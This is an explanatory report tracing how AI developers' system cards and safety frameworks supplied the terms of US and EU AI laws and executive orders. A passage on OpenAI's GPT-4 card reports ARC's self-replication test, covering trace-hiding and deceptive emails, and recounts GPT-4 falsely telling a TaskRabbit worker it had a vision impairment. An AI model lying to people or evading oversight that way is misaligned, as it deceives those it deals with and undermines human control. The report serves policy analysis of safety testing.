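# How developer system cards supply the vocabulary of AI legislation

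## What system cards are and which laws draw on them

A system card is a report in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer describes what one of its systems can do, which risks the developer tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards it added. Developers normally publish the card on the day they release the system. No law required these reports when companies like OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began writing them. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have drawn up rules for these companies, and some of the terms in those rules appeared earlier in the companies' documents.

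California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mentions system cards by name. It is a safety law for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model they release. Section 22757.12(c)(3) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers publish the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The act defines twelve terms, from "affiliate" to "property", but does not define "system card" or "model card", so legislators left the meaning of both to the industry that uses them.

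### From model cards to system cards

The term "model card" is older than "system card". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model should come with a one- to two-page record. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They were concerned about bias. Commercial face recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they made more errors on darker-skinned women.

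The card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine headings. The developer names the model and its version, states which uses are intended and which are out of scope, describes the test data, and reports performance separately for groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea partly from the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components, and the out-of-scope entry from warning labels on food and toys. They wrote sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They also expected officials to read the cards, and thought this could help regulators decide what to ask about a model.

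Four years later, Meta published the first document it called a system card, a prototype dated 23 February 2022 that covered the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why the company thought model cards were too narrow. A product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions. The same image classifier may also flag harmful posts in one product and help to recommend posts in another, so a reader learns little about either product from a card for the classifier alone. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a fuller card for business users, credits Meta with formalising the concept.

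In June 2023, Meta announced 22 system cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram, on subjects such as search, notifications and suggested accounts. Fortune (2023) presented them as a look inside the platforms' ranking systems. The cards were meant to help ordinary users understand why they saw particular content, and were not safety reports in the present sense.

OpenAI used the same name for a report on dangers and safeguards. It began showing its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and posted a system card for that preview version. In March 2023 it appended another to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits "the concepts of model cards and system cards" as inspiration, and the card covers topics such as prompts that ChatGPT refuses and classifiers that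 screen what users type. Meta had used the phrase about two months before OpenAI did, but OpenAI was the first of the two to use it in the sense that matters for frontier AI law.

Developers have never used the terms "system card" and "model card" entirely consistently. Some call a long safety report a model card. The law firm Cooley says in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that people in the industry often use "model card" for the reports that the state laws now require. That may be why the California clause mentions both names.

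A safety framework, unlike a system card, is a developer's standing policy on how to test for severe risks and what to do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

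A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, and the company revises it periodically. In a system card, the developer reports the results of applying the framework to one release. The California Legislature kept the two separate but linked them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and review it yearly, and with each new model must summarise the risk assessments it made under that framework. Because developers use system cards to report on the framework's tests, the cards tend to repeat its vocabulary, and a term in a statute may have come from either document.

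### The legal texts

Eight texts that are law or close to it use the vocabulary of system cards. Three are state laws, one is still a bill, one has lost its legal force, and three never had any (the White House commitments, the vetoed SB 1047 and the voluntary EU code).

| Text | What it is | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Pledges by seven AI companies to the US government | 21 July 2023 | Voluntary; never binding |
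| Executive Order 14110 | US presidential order on AI | 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California bill | August 2024, when it passed the legislature | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under the EU's AI Act | 10 July 2025 | In use; developers may sign it to help show compliance with the Act |
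| SB 53 | California law | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York law | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois law | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In committee at the last recorded action |

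The American state laws are related. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and pay for yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach with a firmer empirical basis. A group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, then wrote a report for the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, without the shutdown and audit provisions. The idea behind SB 53 came from the working group's report, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) sum it up in their title, *Trust but Verify*: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it.

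New York's original RAISE Act required developers to keep a "safety and security protocol". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the amendment as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The amended act instead requires a "frontier AI framework", California's name for a safety framework, and Cooley describes the framework requirements as copied from California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also includes California's system card clause, almost word for word.

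Illinois followed in July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), a local news report, presents the law as building on those of California and New York. Illinois legislators restored the yearly independent audit, which the other two states had dropped. The audit and framework duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The system card clause appears in the Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed act as modelled in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both contain the clause.

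In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises large developers "a single, clear national standard". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses much of California's vocabulary and requires a similar transparency report, though the subsection on that report does not mention system cards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September 2026.

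### Testing where a term came from

A shared word shows that a developer and a legislature used the same language. To find out whether the legislature took it from the developer, one has to reconstruct the order of events and rule out other routes. The same five steps serve for any term:

1. Find the earliest developer document that uses the term in the relevant sense. The sense matters: a search for "system card" leads to Instagram's feed ranking before it leads to anything about safety.
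2. Find the first version of the legal text that contains the term. This is often a draft or an amendment, months older than the governor's signature. In New York, "frontier AI framework" dates from the 2026 amendment, and the act Hochul signed in December 2025 is no evidence for it.
3. Compare the wording, including definitions and lists as well as the term itself.
4. Search the legislative record for a citation. Useful places are the findings at the head of a bill, the analyses that committee staff write for members, hearing testimony and signing statements.
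5. Look for a rival source that either side could have used, such as a standards body, an academic paper, an older statute or an expert commission.

The outcome is one of four verdicts. "Documented borrowing" means that the legislative record cites the developer's document as the reason for the legal wording, as when a committee analysis quotes a company's report to justify an amendment. Only this verdict establishes both that the texts are similar and how the wording reached the law. "Wording match" means that the legal text closely follows earlier developer text, but no record shows how it got there. "Common source" means that developers and lawmakers both took the term from a third party. "Independent origin" means that the term in the law did not come from developers, even if they use it too.

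A case can fall between two of these categories. For example, a legislature may take a phrase from an expert report that drew it from a company's policy. The company is then the indirect origin, and the classification depends on whether the report cites the policy.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing when it would be unlikely otherwise, so a long run of unusual words counts for more than a short stock phrase. The similar treatment of trade secrets in one industry paper and one California law is weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a model card should not oblige companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and seven years later the California Legislature allowed developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish. American disclosure laws have protected trade secrets since at least the federal Freedom of Information Act of 1966, so California's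 drafters did not need a machine learning paper to suggest the idea.

Repetition across several laws can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. All three state texts and the federal bill define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". These four definitions count as one piece of evidence about where the wording came from, since New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's and the federal bill came last. Legislative findings can be second-hand too. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made publication of such frameworks "an industry best practice". The New York State Senate bill repeats this finding in nearly the same words, along with California's declaration that it is leading the world in AI, with New York's name substituted. The New York finding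 is therefore weak evidence of what the state's legislators had read in any company's documents.

A term in a developer document may come from a bill even if the document predates the statute. Bills circulate for months before they pass, and developers read them, so a company may adopt a bill's term while the bill is still in committee.

A missing record is weaker evidence against borrowing than it seems. Much drafting happens in meetings that leave no public record, and the same people move between companies, research institutes and government. *Trust but Verify*, the study by Ziosi and colleagues, describes some of these moves in its notes on contributors. Since working on the study, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI.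 People like these can bring wording with them without citing a document. A close match with no record of borrowing therefore still counts only as a wording match, however likely borrowing may seem.

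## Red-teaming and the hazard list in the 2023 US executive order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the US government. Parts of the order resemble what OpenAI had published seven months earlier about its model GPT-4. OpenAI listed the dangers it looked for and described its use of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Between that publication and the order, OpenAI and six other companies made a set of pledges at the White House.

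### What OpenAI tested in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* groups the risks the company explored under 12 headings. Four concern what the model writes: hallucinations (fluent statements that are false), harmful content, disinformation and influence operations, and privacy. "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" covers bias and uneven performance between groups of people. Two headings, cybersecurity and the proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons, concern help for attackers. "Potential for risky emergent behaviors" covers whether the model could make long-term plans and seek power, and "interactions with other systems" covers what it could do with outside tools. The last three are economic impacts, acceleration (a race between developers that lowers safety standards) and overreliance (users trusting the model too much). OpenAI wrote in a footnote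 that the categories overlap, and that the list would favour some ways of looking at risk even though the company did not offer it as the best possible classification.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. Their fields included chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risk as well as law, education and healthcare. They tested an early version of the model with few safeguards and later versions with more. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worried about.

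For the weapons chapter, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. This was an early measurement of what developers now call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. The testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a check of what suppliers sell, then used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but someone could run the same search for a dangerous compound.

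OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, to test GPT-4 for autonomous replication. ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether such a program, with a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. They broke the problem into tasks, such as sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the current one. In one task GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

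ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. However, it had not tested the version that OpenAI released and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both steps.

### Red-teaming before AI

"Red team" began as a military term. In American war games during the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet side. Officers later used the name for any group ordered to attack its own side's plans. Computer security developed a similar practice. In the early 1970s the US military had "tiger teams" break into its own shared computers, and in a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) got into Pentagon networks. Security companies later sold the service. Their red teams normally imitate a real intruder and pursue a specific goal, such as copying a file, while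 the defenders try to detect them.

AI developers used the phrase more loosely, for exercises that didn't require breaking into anything. In February 2022, researchers at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one model wrote questions to provoke a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. OpenAI had outside experts probe DALL·E 2 that spring. In August, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* described paying crowdworkers to coax harmful answers from chatbots, and the company released nearly 39,000 of their attempts.

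OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that it had used the term "red team" "somewhat differently than traditional usage in cybersecurity". It kept the term for now because its collaborators were used to it, but said it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid false assurances. For a definition, OpenAI quoted *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by dozens of authors from universities, companies and research institutes. The report describes red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI.

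### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The text of the pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The first is to "internal and external red-teaming", with significant attention to weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.

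OpenAI's card has a chapter or a test on each of the five. Self-replication is the most telling match, because in 2023 it was a specialist concern and OpenAI itself called the risk "speculative". The overlap is less exact on weapons. The commitments mention biological, chemical and radiological risks but not nuclear ones, which OpenAI had tested for. They also describe the danger as lower "barriers to entry", a phrase absent from the card's weapons chapter.

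The pledges also relied on the companies' products to define their scope. They covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, which the White House text identified by naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. The companies also promised to publish "transparency reports" on new models, with the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing. California later used the same name in SB 53.

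The White House published the pledges without a drafting history, so it is unclear whether officials or companies proposed the five areas. Officials already knew about red-teaming. In May 2023 the administration had announced a public red-teaming event for AI models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, calls red-teaming "a term of art" for simulating attacks or misuse, and says many AI companies already did it.

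Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration had announced in July that it was developing an executive order, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

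### The definitions in Executive Order 14110

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, defines "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It adds that "dedicated 'red teams'" most often do this work and that they "adopt adversarial methods". In the definition that OpenAI quoted, dedicated red teams also often do the work, and they "seek to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". The two definitions share most of their key words, in the same order.

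Biden's drafters also made substantive changes. They narrowed the target to AI systems and added that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, whereas a traditional red team tries to surprise the defenders. Their examples of what a red team might find include "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and unforeseen behaviour. A model can produce those without an attacker, so the order adopted the loose sense of "red-teaming" that developers had been using since 2022.

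The order's main duties fell on developers of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has been through training on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such risks:

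- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. OpenAI had reasoned similarly when it based its description of GPT-4's risks mainly on an early version with minimal safeguards.

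### The duty to report test results

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, continuing reports from any company developing or intending to develop a dual-use foundation model. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and explain how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and list the safety measures they had taken. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that state legislators later adopted.

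The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Until NIST issued that guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects. These are four of the five areas in the July commitments, listed in the same order.

| Subject | OpenAI's GPT-4 card, March 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Interim reporting list in the order, October 2023 |
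|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons" | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development" | "lowering the barrier to entry", for biological weapons only |
| Cyber | "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" |
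| Tool use | "Interactions with other systems" | "system interaction and tool use" | "use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" |
| Replication | "autonomously replicate" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Societal risks | "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" | "bias and discrimination" | Absent |

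During this interim period the order did not require companies to run any particular test, so a company that had done no red-teaming on these subjects had no results to report. Companies sent their reports to the government, whereas system cards were public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when the administration changed.

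### Which of OpenAI's categories reached the order

Three of the 12 headings in the GPT-4 system card correspond to the hazards in the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Six others appear elsewhere in the order, mostly in its opening statements of policy, and the remaining three do not appear in it.

| Heading in the GPT-4 card | Place in the order | What the order contains |
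|---|---|---|
| Weapons proliferation | Hazard list | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; conventional weapons are missing |
| Cybersecurity | Hazard list | Offensive cyber operations |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Hazard list | Evasion of human control; self-replication is only in the interim reporting list |
| Interactions with other systems | Other parts only | Use of tools, in the interim reporting list |
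| Harmful content | Other parts only | Harmful outputs, in the definition of red-teaming |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Other parts only | Bias and discrimination, in the purpose section and the principle on civil rights |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Other parts only | Disinformation, among the societal harms in the purpose section |
| Privacy | Other parts only | A guiding principle on privacy and civil liberties |
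| Economic impacts | Other parts only | Displaced workers and stifled competition |
| Hallucinations | Does not appear by name | |
| Overreliance | Does not appear by name | |
| Acceleration | Does not appear in the card's sense | Fast progress is a reason for the United States to lead |

The legal basis may explain part of this selection. A president who invokes the Defense Production Act has to connect the duty to national defence, which is easier for nerve agents than for false statements about history. The difference over acceleration is one of policy. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to release GPT-4 without speeding up a race, and they suggested waiting another six months. Biden wrote in the order that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead".

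### NIST's guidance

The order gave NIST 270 days to write a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, along with guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models. NIST released the companion, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, the last day allowed. Like OpenAI's GPT-4 card, it has 12 risk categories, but the two lists differ. It covers two of the card's headings that the order had left out, hallucinations (which it calls "confabulation") and overreliance (which it treats as part of "human-AI configuration"). NIST added environmental impacts and intellectual property, which are not headings in the card. It gave weapons and information security their own categories, but not the evasion of human control.

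NIST AI 800-1 stayed closer to the hazard list. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, repeats the order's term "dual-use foundation model". The guidance covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm and recommends red-teaming, among other methods, to measure that risk. Both NIST documents are voluntary.

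### Revocation and the orders that followed

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that many of the rules the order had called for stayed in place until the responsible agencies rescinded them. The NIST documents were separate publications and did not lapse with the order.

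Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, directing officials to review what agencies had done under the earlier order and to write an action plan for AI. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed in December 2025 and was aimed mainly at state AI laws. It cites the January order and presents American leadership in AI as a source of security and "dominance". Neither of Trump's orders required testing of frontier models.

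Federal testing continued under agreements with developers. The AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several more developers would give the center access to their models before release. The computing news service HPCwire identified them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

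A month later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the first order of his second term on testing frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the level of capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model meets that threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

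This order keeps only one of the three hazards in Biden's list, cyber operations, and does not contain the terms "dual-use foundation model" or "red-teaming." Red-teaming may still come up when the government examines a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, warns that participating companies should expect more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Participation is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result.

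Outsiders cannot tell where the new threshold came from because it is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The access framework itself does not have to be classified, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Several developers have published their own cyber thresholds, but only people with access to the classified threshold can compare them with it.

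On 29 September 2026, Trump published a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described layers of oversight that begin with internal risk reviews and extend to outside auditors and evaluators (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Company boards would then review the auditors' reports. These terms describe corporate control more than security testing. The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

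Biden's hazard list has lasted better in the states. In July 2025, the dangerous capabilities listed in California's SB 53 included help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and evading the control of a developer or user (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

### Where each term came from

The term "red-teaming" is a case of common source, since soldiers and security specialists had used it for decades and parts of the US government ran their own red teams. The definition in Executive Order 14110, however, is best classed as a wording match. The order does not cite the GPT-4 card, and its drafters may have gone straight to the 2020 report that OpenAI quoted. In that case the definition would also have a common source, though the report's lead author worked for OpenAI.

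The order's term "dual-use foundation model" originated independently of developer system cards. Researchers at Stanford University introduced "foundation model" in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, and can be adapted to many tasks. The order repeats much of that description. "Dual-use" is older and comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

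On weapons and cyber operations, the executive order and developer system cards both drew on government concerns that long predate language models. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO, so the borrowing on weapons partly went from governments to developers.

The order's mention of evading human control and ARC's test probably have a common source. The test covered the same subject, including hiding traces and avoiding shutdown, but the order words it differently. Academic researchers had written about machines that resist human control for years before OpenAI tested for it.

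The case for borrowing from developers is strongest for self-replication and tool use, where the wording matches. OpenAI reported on both in March 2023 and in July signed a pledge to test for both, and both were in the order's reporting list by October. The White House presented the order as building on the companies' commitments, so the terms probably reached the order through the pledge. But it did not cite the GPT-4 card as the reason for either item, so there is no documented proof of borrowing. ARC, which designed and ran the self-replication test, also deserves part of the credit for that item.

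The name "covered frontier model" is weak evidence of borrowing, because developers and officials were both using "frontier" for the most capable models by July 2023. The term's legal effect depends on the level of cyber capability at which the NSA applies it. That threshold is classified, so this report can't judge whether it was borrowed.

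## Company safety frameworks as a legal duty

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had published its framework two years before the act passed, and OpenAI published its own three months after Anthropic. Until SB 53 took effect, no AI law in the United States required either company to follow its framework.

### How the first frameworks worked

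A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and states in advance which safeguards it will add if a model has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's principle as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft.

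The idea of responsible scaling policies came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 for self-replication. It published its own explanation of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, credits "the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR".

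Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

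In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model would not pass a dangerous level between rounds. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and required board approval for any changes to the policy.

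OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) called it a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. It covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In each area, staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its highest rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

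An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. It could only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI kept this division of roles when it revised the framework in 2025. At both companies, then, people inside the company that wanted to release a model made the final judgement on whether it was safe enough.

### From Seoul to Sacramento

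Governments first collectively asked companies for safety frameworks in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies promised to develop and publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's trade press report *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and no government could enforce them.

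California legislators were already working on a binding version. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" before they trained a large model. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of its developer's protocol. New York legislators also used the term "safety and security protocol" in the original RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025.

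Early versions of SB 53 also used the name "safety and security protocols". The name changed on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists "recasting safety and security protocols as frontier AI frameworks" among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The renamed duty applied only to the largest developers. The analysis also lists the removal of independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030.

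The new name was closer to the industry's terms. Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework, and in February 2025 Meta had published a document with exactly the new name, *Frontier AI Framework*. But legislators took the definition from the earlier bills, keeping the phrase SB 1047 had used to describe its protocol, "documented technical and organizational protocols".

In finding (l) of the act, the California Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of safety frameworks. Its stated reason for making the practice compulsory was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". California therefore based the duty partly on what the better-documented companies already did.

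### The ten subjects of a framework

Section 22757.12(a) of the act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The table compares them with the second version of Anthropic's policy, which was in force, with small revisions, from October 2024 to February 2026. Legislators wrote and passed SB 53 during that period.

| Subject in SB 53 | Counterpart in Anthropic's policy and the plans published with it | Part with no match |
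|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and industry best practices | Security plans aligned with ISO 27001, an information security standard | Standards outside security |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "Capability Thresholds" | None |
| 3. Mitigations based on the assessments | "Required Safeguards" for each threshold | None |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports for the people who decide | None |
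| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | External expert input on both kinds of assessment | Assessment by the outsiders themselves |
| 6. Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | A public changelog, and rules on when to retest a model | The test for new disclosures |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | The ASL-3 Security Standard | None |
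| 8. Critical safety incidents | Procedures for security breaches and for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) | The general category of "critical safety incident" |
| 9. Internal governance | The Responsible Scaling Officer and internal reporting of noncompliance | None |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Access controls and monitoring; a written case on misalignment once a model can do advanced AI research | Internal risks from less capable models |

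Anthropic's policy had some counterpart to every subject and closely matched five of the ten in substance. The committee record shows a separate history for the second subject, capability thresholds. The unmatched parts mostly involve outsiders, through recognised standards, independent assessors, and incidents or changes that the company must disclose. A company writing its own policy had less reason to include these.

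The list omits the promise in Anthropic's policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The companies at Seoul had made a similar promise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model, but not to name any condition under which it would withhold the model.

Newer company documents can take their wording from the law, so matches between the two don't show that legislators borrowed from companies. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the act and drew on the act's wording. The framework covers all ten subjects and uses the statutory term "critical safety incident". Its passage on internal use refers to "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", almost exactly the wording that ends California's tenth subject. Third parties have sped up this transfer. METR (2025) released a fill-in template for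 a safety framework into the public domain, drawing mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on elements common to existing company policies.

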